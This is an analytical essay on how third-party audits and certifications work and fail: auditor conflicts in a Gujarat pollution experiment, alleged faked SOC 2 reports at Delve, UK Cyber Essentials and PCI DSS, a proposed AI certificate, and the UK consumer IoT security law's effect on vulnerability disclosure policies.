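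Under the scheme, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 ($800). At those prices, many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

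### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Before the 2009 audits, the researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. The others kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss it.
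- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not which plants would get one.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

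To score accuracy, the researchers compared an auditor's reading *a* of each pollutant with the repeat reading *r*, and divided the difference by the standard deviation *σ* of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary:

*d* = (*a* − *r*) ÷ *σ*.

To use invented figures, if an auditor reported 140 units, the repeat check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −0.6. A perfect match scored zero. Dividing by the standard deviation let the researchers average scores for pollutants measured in different units.

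### Auditors became more honest

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at plants that hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The table shows approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Who chose the auditor? | Within the limit, according to the auditor | Within the limit, according to the repeat check | Gap |
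|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| The researchers | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old system, many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they protected the client and looked less suspicious than very low readings. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat checks found only 19% in that range.

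The evidence suggests that the new system worked by changing how audit firms behaved, rather than by attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it than when the plant had hired it. These firms evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

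### The worst polluters cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the reduction is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of breaking the rules, so the high readings were probably real.

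The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties help explain how pollution could fall with little change in compliance. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70%. The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest audit, and they made nearly all the reductions.

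In the inequality *c* < *b* + *pL*, better audits raised *p*, the chance of being caught, at every plant, but *L*, the resulting loss, was large only for the worst polluters. The regulator imposed that loss. About one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the study, so plant owners had good reason to take the threat seriously. Honest audits without a regulator to act on them seem unlikely to have reduced pollution much, though the experiment did not test this. Without a regulator, a voluntary code needs someone else, such as a large customer, to act on a bad report.

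### Which change mattered most?

The researchers had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so the randomised evidence supports only the whole package. The evidence about individual changes is weaker.

The best clue comes from the start of the second year, when assigned auditors began to receive pay for accuracy. The pollution they reported had been drifting down during the first year, but it then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus made auditors more accurate. However, they did not randomly choose which auditors were offered the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same moment.

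The evidence on repeat checks is more tentative. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at one plant that hired them became more accurate at other plants that hired them, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check their readings there too.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring pollution properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per plant than not measuring it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. A typical auditor who started measuring properly therefore earned slightly less than before. The higher fee made an honest audit affordable, but if nobody had been checking, an auditor could have kept the money without taking the measurements.

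Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work better together. Random assignment removes *F*, because an auditor cannot win or lose the client, but the plant can still offer a bribe. Repeat checks raise *q* and make a bribe riskier to accept. If plants could still choose their auditors, though, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would continue to attract clients.

The paper puts the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but calls these numbers far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with auditors.

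### Why start-ups need a SOC 2 report

Technology start-ups buy audits in a market with a similar conflict of interest. When a start-up tries to sell software to a large company, the buyer often asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on how the supplier protects data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. No law requires the report, but a start-up without one can lose the sale. Scytale, a company that sells help with compliance, advertised this problem on billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week in June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*. Scytale profits when start-ups worry about losing sales, but the pressure on them seems real.

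The supplier describes its system and lists its controls, such as daily backups or checks on who can open customer files. It also signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must then choose its tests, examine the evidence and write its own conclusions. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

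A SOC 2 report on the ten-person chatbot company would cover the security of shoppers' data but would not normally show whether the bot invents refunds. SOC 2 is still a useful comparison because it is a voluntary standard that many small software firms adopt under pressure from customers.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sold software that promised to prepare companies for audits such as SOC 2 in days instead of months. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and investors later valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). It had been through Y Combinator, a well-known programme that funds and advises start-ups.

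In March 2026 an anonymous group of Delve's customers accused the company of faking compliance. Their account (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*) draws on a once-public spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft audit reports. It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them with little or no examination.

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 draft SOC 2 reports. The most widely repeated claim, that 493 of the drafts were nearly identical, overstates this finding. The sentence comes from the section where a company describes its own system, so a shared template could explain it innocently, although each company would still have to check that the sentence was true.

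The allegations about the auditors' section are more serious. All 259 draft Type II reports contained the same tests and conclusions, including a sentence with the same missing word. Every one stated that there had been no significant changes to key people's roles during the audit period. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of such a quiet period, and that the companies were independent of each other. The chance that all 259 had one would be

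0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about one in 600,000. The 95% is invented, but copying is clearly a better explanation than luck. Some drafts also contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had filled in its description of the company. If auditors had not yet seen the evidence, they could not have reached those conclusions honestly.

Drafts alone don't show what auditors did later, because an auditor could have tested everything and then corrected the text. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports and says the wording was the same. The group published the leaked files, so other people can check these comparisons, but it is much harder for them to check what evidence an auditor examined.

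DeepDelver also describes how easily a customer could go along with this. The author's company accepted ready-made minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. The process took about four hours plus two hours per employee, or 24 hours for a ten-person company. When the author's company later did the work properly, it took more than 200 hours.

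The prices were also low. Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included, after the company said it was considering a competitor. DeepDelver says a contact at an audit firm separately offered two audits for less than $2,000 in total. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across both. As in Gujarat, such a low price gives customers reason to suspect that the auditor will skip tests.

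### Delve's response

After an anonymous email first made the accusations in December 2025, Delve's chief executive told customers that the claims were false, their audit reports remained valid and the spreadsheet had become public through human error. Delve later attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and offered customers free re-audits. The website Development Corporate reports that Accorp, the audit firm named in most of the leaked SOC 2 drafts, denied any affiliation with Delve.

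Delve's chief operating officer then announced that "YC and Delve have parted ways", and Delve's page disappeared from Y Combinator's website, according to Tech Daily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Delve lost a valuable connection, but Y Combinator's decision does not establish that the allegations are true.

No court, regulator or professional body appears to have ruled on the allegations against Delve. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action. Law firms have also been investigating a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to help train AI. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames the breach on Mercor's reliance on Delve, but it treats Delve's guilt as settled and advertises a discount on another compliance company's services. Even a false report would not by itself prove that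 a proper audit could have prevented the breach.

### What buyers could have checked

A careful buyer could have found some of the alleged problems in a single report. The Type II drafts listed five areas as covered, including availability and privacy, but DeepDelver found tests for only one, security. One entry listed insurance against cyberattacks as a control, but the auditor's conclusion below it was about whether any attacks had occurred. A buyer could also have looked up the audit firm's licence number, which in one draft belonged to a different firm from the one named on the cover.

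Other problems were visible only to someone who compared several reports. Suppliers usually keep SOC 2 reports confidential because they describe security arrangements, so a small buyer might see only one that came through Delve and could not know that hundreds of others used the same words. A large company with many suppliers was better able to compare reports. Some of the evidence was also public. DeepDelver examined 322 web pages where Delve's customers advertised their SOC 2 controls and found the same list on 321 of them.

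Some buyers made the simplest check, which was to ask for the documents behind the report, such as the latest risk assessment or security test results. The author's company could not answer their questions honestly, lost several deals while it tried to catch up, and eventually did the work. Scrutiny by customers therefore changed this company's conduct, but only after it already had a clean report.

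According to DeepDelver, many other buyers never opened the report and only recorded that they had received it. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver similarly calls SOC 2 a "checkbox exercise", but notes that he has not verified the allegations himself.

Not checking a supplier's report can be rational for each buyer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proper review costs $500, 1% of reports are false, and spotting a false one spares the buyer an expected loss of $20,000. The average benefit is $200, so the buyer skips the review. But if the supplier has 50 similar customers, one shared review would be worth $10,000 to them in total. Each customer has reason to hope that another will do the checking, and confidentiality makes findings harder to share.

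The employee who approves a supplier may have even less reason to look closely. If something goes wrong, a report on file shows that the employee followed procedure. Much of the harm from a breach also falls on people whose data leaks, and they had no part in choosing the supplier.

A supplier has its own reason not to ask questions, since a quick pass gets it the sale. This may be short-sighted. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a certification is flawed, the company that relied on it may be the one to face legal trouble.

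### Taking the choice away from the client

The Gujarat reforms would be harder to impose under a voluntary code, because a chatbot company that disliked its auditor could leave the code, whereas the state's plants had to accept the auditor they were given. The American chemical distributors' association could impose a single auditor because its members needed to keep their suppliers.

A large retailer that buys from many small AI companies could do something similar by choosing the auditor for all of them, pooling their fees and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. If an audit cost an invented $5,000 and repeating it cost the same, checking one supplier in five would add an average of $1,000 per supplier, or 20%. The fee would still be a burden on a ten-person company, but one audit that several retailers accepted would be cheaper than a separate review for each retailer.

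Repeat checks also need something that two people can measure in the same way. The teams in Gujarat used the same methods on the same pollutants, so a large gap between their readings was hard to explain away. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot company has a good risk committee, but if they ask its bot the same questions and count errors in the same way, they should agree much more closely on how often it promises a refund that the shop does not offer.

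A chatbot may even be easier to check than a factory. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. A tester can question a chatbot through a shop's website, as any customer would, without the company knowing. The results could differ if the company updated the bot between the audit and the second team's check, so the second team would have to test soon after the auditor and allow for some variation.

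## Security rules that customers and payment networks impose on small firms

The British government's Cyber Essentials certificate is simpler than a SOC 2 report. It covers five basic defences against cyberattacks, and a customer can make it a condition of a sale. Shops face similar pressure from their banks to meet the card-payment standard PCI DSS.

### Five controls and two levels of checking

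Cyber Essentials grew out of government investigations into attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, recalls that the attackers were capable but their techniques were not advanced, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped them from getting further. She heads industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which owns the scheme. It launched in 2014 and requires all five:

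- Firewalls block unwanted connections between the company's network and the internet.
- Secure configuration means changing default passwords and switching off services that nobody needs.
- User access control limits each person to the accounts and data the job requires.
- Malware protection stops known malicious software from running.
- Security update management means promptly installing fixes for known flaws.

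For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a company fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs off the answers and an assessor reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on testing of a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year. The basic one costs from £320 plus VAT, depending on the size of the organisation, according to a guide by Pyralink. The company also has to pay for staff time and for fixing any gaps.

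The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), explains that central government has required the certificate since 2014 for contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. DSIT runs the scheme with the NCSC. More than 340 certification bodies compete for applicants' fees, so an assessor has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. Some certification bodies also advise the companies they assess.

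### Few small firms have it

In *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, divides the official count of certificates by the number of businesses with employees. The last column of the table comes from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*.

| Staff | Certified, year to June 2024 | Certified, year to June 2026 | Had heard of the scheme |
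|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 10–49 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 25% |
| 50–249 | 17.6% | 23.8% | 56% |
| 250 or more | 40.4% | 51.6% | 64% |

The ten-person chatbot company would fall in the second row, where about one firm in 14 has a certificate. The true shares are probably a little lower, because one company can hold several certificates and the count includes charities and public bodies.

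In the government's survey, 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, but only 5% said they adhered to the scheme. Most businesses with the controls had therefore adopted them without certifying, though some may have got the idea from the scheme's published guidance.

### What makes firms certify

Applicants must give a reason for wanting the certificate. In the year to June 2026, 40% wanted to give their customers confidence and 30% wanted to improve their security. Another 12% needed the certificate for a commercial contract and 11% for a government one. CyberSmart classes 29% of certificates as required by someone else, including regulators and insurers, but notes that a firm hoping to reassure its customers may be under much the same pressure. One small technology firm told the government's researchers that it was looking into the scheme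 "purely because clients are asking for it".

In DSIT's late 2023 survey of current and former certificate holders, 35% named government contracts as their main reason for first certifying. This is higher than the figure from the application form, partly because the form also covers renewals. Holders surveyed said that a third of all the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate.

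A contract like that can easily justify the cost of certification. Suppose the chatbot company would spend £1,200 on the fee and staff time, and a large retailer's contract would bring it £10,000 in profit. (Apart from the fee, these numbers are invented.) The certificate is worth getting if it raises the company's chance of winning the contract by more than 12 percentage points. If the retailer refuses to deal with uncertified suppliers, the certificate will raise the chance by far more than that. The retailer can reject the company for lacking a certificate, without having to catch it doing anything wrong.

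However, only 3% of businesses in the government's survey required Cyber Essentials of their suppliers. Among large businesses the share was 26%, up from 10% a year earlier, so small suppliers may soon face this requirement more often. CyberSmart estimates that certified companies renew 85% to 90% of their certificates.

### Tests against real attacks

The scheme works only if it gets companies to adopt controls they would otherwise lack and those controls stop attacks. There is better evidence that the controls stop attacks than that the scheme gets companies to adopt them.

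According to DSIT, a 2015 study by Such and colleagues found that the Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of 200 known software vulnerabilities. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives the same study's result as 131 out of 200, or about 66%. The higher figure probably includes vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigated. A follow-up at 20 small and medium-sized businesses had a similar split, with 69% of vulnerabilities mitigated, 29% partly mitigated and 1.5% not mitigated at all.

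Badva and colleagues then reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's reports. They drew each attack as a tree of events and marked a total of 209 points where a control could have blocked an attack. The five controls would have been enough at 108 of these points, or 52%. At another 55, they would have worked only in combination with other measures, such as staff training or monitoring. At the remaining 46, only other measures would have worked.

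The controls were most effective at the first step of the attack, where they would have stopped 25 of the 45 breaches by themselves and another 19 when combined with other measures. Once attackers were inside a network, companies more often needed measures that the scheme leaves out, including backups.

This is good evidence that the five controls are a sensible choice. But the researchers worked with hindsight and had to assume that companies would have applied the controls properly. They also studied only attacks that had succeeded, so the study can't show how often certified companies suffer breaches compared with others.

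### What certificate holders say about themselves

The evidence on whether the scheme changes what companies do is much weaker. For DSIT's evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 88% said the scheme had taught them more about reducing their risks. The evaluators did not try to compare numbers of successful attacks, since these can be rare and companies may not report them.

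The holders also rated how fully they would have adopted each control without certification. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, and the most common rating for every control was 10. Taken literally, these ratings mean the certificate changed very little. The evaluators suggest that careful companies were more likely to certify, or that holders overestimated what they would have done without it.

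They also found that organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their own security as holders were, and attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified organisations. That may be right, but the holders could be overconfident too, which would make their praise for the scheme less reliable.

The interviews provide some firmer evidence. One large business said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of their working lives, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Marl International, which makes LED lighting, found it already met about 90% of the basic requirements. When it moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessment revealed faults that the company could then fix. These are a few favourable examples, but the second suggests that hands-on testing can find problems that a questionnaire misses.

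### The 92% figure

The UK government often cites the statistic that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. In a speech the government published in October 2024, the minister responsible said "we can now prove that it does" when referring to whether the scheme improves security. The NCSC has presented the same figure as "92% more resilient".

The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that eligible companies get with their certificate. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was 80%. DSIT says that one compares certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate. This is better than a comparison with businesses in general, but it doesn't isolate the scheme's effect, because companies that join may differ from those that don't.

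Let *s* be the claims that certified companies would have made without the scheme, as a share of other policyholders' claims, and let *t* be the share of those claims that remains after certification. A 92% gap means that

*s* × *t* = 0.08.

If the two groups would have made the same number of claims without certification, *s* is 1 and certification cut claims by 92%. But if the certified companies would have made only a tenth as many claims anyway because they were more careful, *s* is 0.1, *t* is 0.8 and certification cut claims by 20%.

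Certificate holders seem to have been more careful to begin with. Nearly half (47%) also used another security standard or guidance, compared with 28% of organisations that had never been certified. But companies that handle personal data for the government may be more attractive targets, which would raise *s*.

The insurance could also distort the comparison. Certified companies with a turnover below £20 million get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Some already have a larger policy elsewhere and may claim on that instead. It is unclear how the uncertified organisations came to have the same policy. If they paid for it, they may have expected to need it. The controls probably prevent some claims, given how they performed in the technical tests, but the 92% figure is not a usable estimate of how many.

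### Card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets rules for protecting card details. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard impose it on the banks that process payments for shops, and the banks write it into their contracts with the shops. A network can fine a bank, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop or stop handling its card payments. Large merchants generally need an outside assessment, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

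The standard is longer than Cyber Essentials, but a small shop can avoid much of it by having a specialist company process the whole payment. The shop then never handles the card number and has far fewer questions to answer. A chatbot company could reduce its risks in the same way by leaving refunds to the shop's existing payment system.

Small firms may follow the standard without knowing much about it. In DSIT's survey, only 1% of uncertified organisations with fewer than ten staff said they used PCI DSS, compared with 13% of those with 250 or more. Far more than 1% of very small firms presumably take cards. Some may leave compliance to their payment company, and others may have signed the bank's form and forgotten it. These answers can't be used to estimate how many small merchants comply or how often banks penalise those that don't. PCI DSS is therefore better evidence of how a rule can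 reach small firms than of how it affects their security.

Under both schemes, a small firm answers set questions about specific defences, and it may lose business if it refuses. The bank has more power than most customers, because a shop can replace one lost contract more easily than it can do without card payments. The model provider is the nearest equivalent to the bank in AI, and its terms bind the companies that build on its model.

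### Proposals for an AI certificate

In November 2024 the British government consulted on a similar scheme for AI. AI Management Essentials is a self-assessment of how a company manages its AI, and the government suggested that its AI suppliers might have to complete it. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* summarises the 65 responses. An overwhelming majority agreed that a procurement requirement would give companies a strong incentive to improve. But respondents also wanted some kind of audit to check the self-assessments, and most accepted that the requirement could put small suppliers at a disadvantage. Companies that bought their AI from others said they often couldn't see enough of it to answer the questions.

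In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or require it in procurement. DSIT plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* focuses first on the people who would conduct outside checks on AI, and proposes a voluntary code of ethics for them.

The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) has since revived the idea. Business News Wales' *UK Government’s AI Reset ‘Must Build Trust Among Small Firms’* (2026) reports that the FSB published *The Confidence Code* in July 2026. According to CyberSmart's *AI Essentials*, the FSB wants a Responsible AI Essentials certificate that combines self-assessment with an independent audit. The FSB also found that only 3% of small businesses held Cyber Essentials in 2025, partly because of the cost and time.

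CyberSmart, which could profit from another certificate, suggests a lighter version. An assessor would review selected evidence and run technical tests only on AI systems that can reach sensitive data or take important actions. The questions would depend on what a system can do. For instance, a company might have to state which actions need a person's approval, whether it keeps a record of the system's actions, and whether it can withdraw the system's access.

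An assessor could check safeguards like these about as easily as a firewall. If a chatbot company says its bot can't pay out more than £50 without approval, a tester can ask the bot for £60. But a bot with no access to payments can still promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. That is the chatbot company's most obvious problem, and the certificate wouldn't cover it unless the assessment included the accuracy of answers.

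Cyber Essentials was designed around attacks that investigators had already traced to a few missing defences. The designers of an AI certificate would need similar evidence about which safeguards prevent the mistakes that small companies' AI systems make, and they would need buyers to ask for the certificate. After twelve years as a requirement for some government contracts, Cyber Essentials has reached about 7% of firms with 10 to 49 staff. An AI certificate that no customer required would probably reach fewer.

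## Connected devices: a voluntary British code that became law

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make or sell internet-connected consumer products, such as video doorbells, baby monitors and smart speakers. Some of its rules became law in April 2024. Every year since 2018, researchers have counted how many manufacturers follow one of these rules, so there are figures from both the voluntary and the compulsory period.

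The code had 13 guidelines, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024). (IoT stands for Internet of Things, meaning connected devices.) The government introduced a bill in November 2021, and the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act followed in December 2022. Ministers signed the detailed regulations in September 2023, which took effect on 29 April 2024.

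The law covers only the first three of the 13 guidelines. Manufacturers may no longer use universal or easily guessed default passwords. They must publish a way to report security flaws, and they must state the minimum period for which a product will get security updates. The other ten guidelines, such as making it easy for users to delete their data, are still voluntary. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, with up to £20,000 more for each day a breach continues.

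### A rule that anyone can check

Suppose a security researcher finds that strangers can watch a family through its baby monitor. If the maker has a vulnerability disclosure policy, a web page explains how to report the flaw and what will happen next. Good practice is for the company to reply within a day or two and fix the flaw, usually within 30 to 90 days, before anyone publishes the details. Without such a page, the researcher may keep quiet, ask an official body for help or publish the flaw while the monitors are still unsafe.

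Such a policy is fairly cheap. Manufacturers and industry associations told researchers working for DSIT that the law's requirements were generally straightforward, apart from the one on update periods. The ten-person chatbot company could do something similar by setting up a page where outsiders can report that the bot has revealed another shopper's order, and having someone read the reports.

Checking whether a company has a policy also takes little time. Assuming ten minutes per website, one person could check 491 manufacturers in about 82 hours. The hypothetical inspector from earlier, who needs five days per company, would take 11 years.

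Copper Horse, a security company, does this check every year for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company chooses the manufacturers. The researchers add the makers of the best-selling connected products at popular retailers around the world, and remove companies that have closed or stopped selling such products. Every manufacturer on the list counts equally, so an obscure maker of light bulbs has the same weight as Apple.

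| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | Progress of the code and the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | Government publishes the code |
| 2019 | 13.30% | |
| 2020 | 18.90% | |
| 2021 | 21.60% | Government introduces the bill |
| 2022 | 27.11% | The Act passes |
| 2023 | 23.99% | Ministers sign the regulations; Copper Horse enlarges its sample |
| 2024 | 35.59% | The law takes effect |
| 2025 | 40.53% | |

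Three years after the code came out, nearly four in five manufacturers still had no policy. The share with one had more than doubled since 2018, but there are no figures from before the code, so nobody can tell how much of that growth it caused. Industry representatives told DSIT's researchers that companies do not start compliance work until the legal text is final. If that is right, the code mainly gave companies early notice of what the law would require.

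### Whether the law sped things up

From 2018 to 2022 the share rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about 4.4 a year. From 2023 to 2025 it rose by 16.5 points, or about 8.3 a year. The two periods are not really comparable, so the difference is not good evidence that the law nearly doubled the pace.

In 2023 Copper Horse enlarged its sample from 332 manufacturers to 446. DSIT reports that about 31% of the original group had a policy that year, so the fall to 24% came from the added companies, hardly any of which had one. If the second period starts in 2022, the rise is 4.5 points a year, almost the same as in the first period. That figure is probably too low, because the added companies pulled down the later results. But the 8.3-point figure is an average of just two annual changes, 11.6 points and 4.9, and the second is close to the first period's pace. Panesar and colleagues describe the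 growth as "not an accelerated trend" and do not expect every manufacturer to have a policy until about 2040.

Sampling explains only part of the jump in 2024. In the previous edition of the series, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Neve and Rogers (2024) found 163 manufacturers with a policy, up from 107 the year before. Only 34 companies were new to the list, so at least about 20 existing ones must have adopted a policy.

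Even so, the British law may not have been their reason. The sample is global, and some of the companies may not sell in Britain. The EU adopted its own law, the Cyber Resilience Act, in October 2024, and manufacturers will need a disclosure policy to comply with it by December 2027, so a company that published one in 2025 could have been preparing for that. Between 2023 and 2025 the share with a policy rose from 19% to 47% among manufacturers based in Europe, from 29% to 45% in North America and from 25% to 35% in Asia. The larger rise in Europe could mean that the British law mattered most to companies nearby, or that European companies were preparing for the EU's rules.

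Some companies may also have acted before the law required them to, which would hide part of its effect. If a company read the bill in 2021 and published a policy in 2022 because of it, that policy would count towards the growth in the earlier period.

A better comparison would use similar manufacturers that the law does not affect. The closest group in the series is 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, which the consumer law does not cover. In 2023, 42 of them already had a policy, and 44 did in 2024 and 2025. With so little room to improve, they are not much use as a control group. Still, about 90% of them had a policy without this law requiring it, perhaps because business customers ask about security, though Copper Horse did not study the reasons.

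### The detail that British law requires

A company's policy must also say when it will acknowledge a report and send updates, and compliance with this requirement is better evidence of the law's effect. Since 2020 Copper Horse has tested whether policies give some information about timing. In 2025, 136 of the 491 manufacturers (27.70%) had a policy that did.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
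| Manufacturers with a policy | 107 | 163 | 199 |
| Those whose policy also gave timings | 42 | 97 | 136 |
| Share of policies that gave timings | 39% | 60% | 68% |

A general trend towards openness might lead more companies to publish a policy, but it is less clear that it would lead them to add the specific detail British law requires. Most of the change came in 2024, the year the law took effect.

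Some companies also mentioned the law on their websites. Neve and Rogers found no way to report a flaw to Casio in 2023, but a year later its British site had a page headed "PSTI Report a Vulnerability". TP-Link, Logitech, Yale and several others had published pages about their compliance. Hoover instead stopped accepting new users for one of its older apps on the day the law took effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the law changed what some manufacturers did, although it doesn't show how many.

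### Newcomers and smaller companies

Copper Horse added 68 manufacturers to its list in 2025, and only 16 of them (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the companies already on the list, so new companies lower the average. Existing companies are also slow to change. In 2025, the law's second year, 24 of them adopted a policy, fewer than one in ten of those without one, and five that had a policy no longer had one.

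In his foreword to the 2025 results, John Moor, who runs the IoT Security Foundation, writes that smaller vendors and newer entrants "still lag far behind public expectations". The figures support his claim about newer entrants. He may well be right about smaller vendors too, but Panesar and colleagues do not sort the manufacturers by number of employees. DSIT's researchers surveyed too few companies to compare large and small ones, though industry interviewees told them that small firms have less time to follow new rules.

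This gap would be easy to fill. DSIT's researchers listed 394 manufacturers that sold connected products in Britain and found that at least 28% had fewer than 50 employees. They built that list partly from Copper Horse's data, which anyone can download. Somebody could match the list against the data to find out how many of the small companies have a policy.

### Pages that nobody can use

A count of policies can't detect symbolic adoption. Casio's new page linked to a reporting form that outsiders could not open, because the company had set the permissions wrongly. It still passed the stricter test. Citizen sold a smartwatch with a policy that covered only the accompanying app. The security company ADT explained on its British blog that manufacturers must provide a public contact for reporting flaws, but Neve and Rogers could not find one on its own site. (Its parent company had one elsewhere.)

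Panesar and colleagues discuss the same problem under the heading "Tick-box Compliance?" Many recent adopters put their policy in a legal section of the website or somewhere people could find only through a search engine. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

There is a little evidence on whether companies answer the reports they get. HackerOne, which handles reports for many manufacturers, publishes how often each one responds within the times HackerOne recommends. The figure was 11% for the exercise-bike maker Peloton and 33% for the barbecue maker Weber. Weber seems to have adopted its policy because of the law. Some flaws take a long time to investigate, so slow replies don't always mean a company is ignoring people.

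A policy can leave a researcher worse off if staff don't understand it. In 2018 a researcher found that a York council app exposed other users' personal data, and reported this through the council's advertised programme. The council announced a data breach and reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence.

Companies' own accounts of their compliance are not very reliable either. In early 2024, shortly before the law took effect, 19 of 33 manufacturers (58%) told DSIT's researchers that they already published a way to report flaws for all their products. The researchers checked the websites of 70 manufacturers and found that only 18 (26%) fully met the requirement. Part of the difference may come from who agreed to talk. The researchers could persuade only 33 of nearly 400 manufacturers to take part, and some of the others seemed afraid to admit that they did not comply.

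### Making shops responsible

The law also applies to importers and retailers. According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, retailers have duties concerning the statement of compliance that must accompany each product, and they must investigate possible failures and act on them. Manufacturers still attest to their own compliance, but retailers now have a legal reason to ask for the statement. About 70% of the manufacturers in DSIT's survey said distributors or retailers had already contacted them about compliance.

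A shop's request may matter more to a small manufacturer than the maximum fine, because losing a large retailer's orders could easily cost more than complying. Contracts that require Cyber Essentials create a similar incentive.

Copper Horse takes small samples of popular connected products at large retailers and checks whether the manufacturers have a policy. The table covers the retailers it sampled in all three years.

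| Retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Amazon UK, Currys, John Lewis | 56% | 69% | 87% |
| EU: five retailers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| US: Best Buy, Target, Walmart | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In 2025 all 15 manufacturers sampled at each of Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy. Argos is not in the table because Copper Horse added it in 2024. Moor (2026) calls the retailer results "the direct impact" of the British regulations. In the first year the British figure rose by 13 points, the EU's by 5 and America's by 7, which fits that view. But in the second year the American retailers improved most, by 32 points, although America had no such law.

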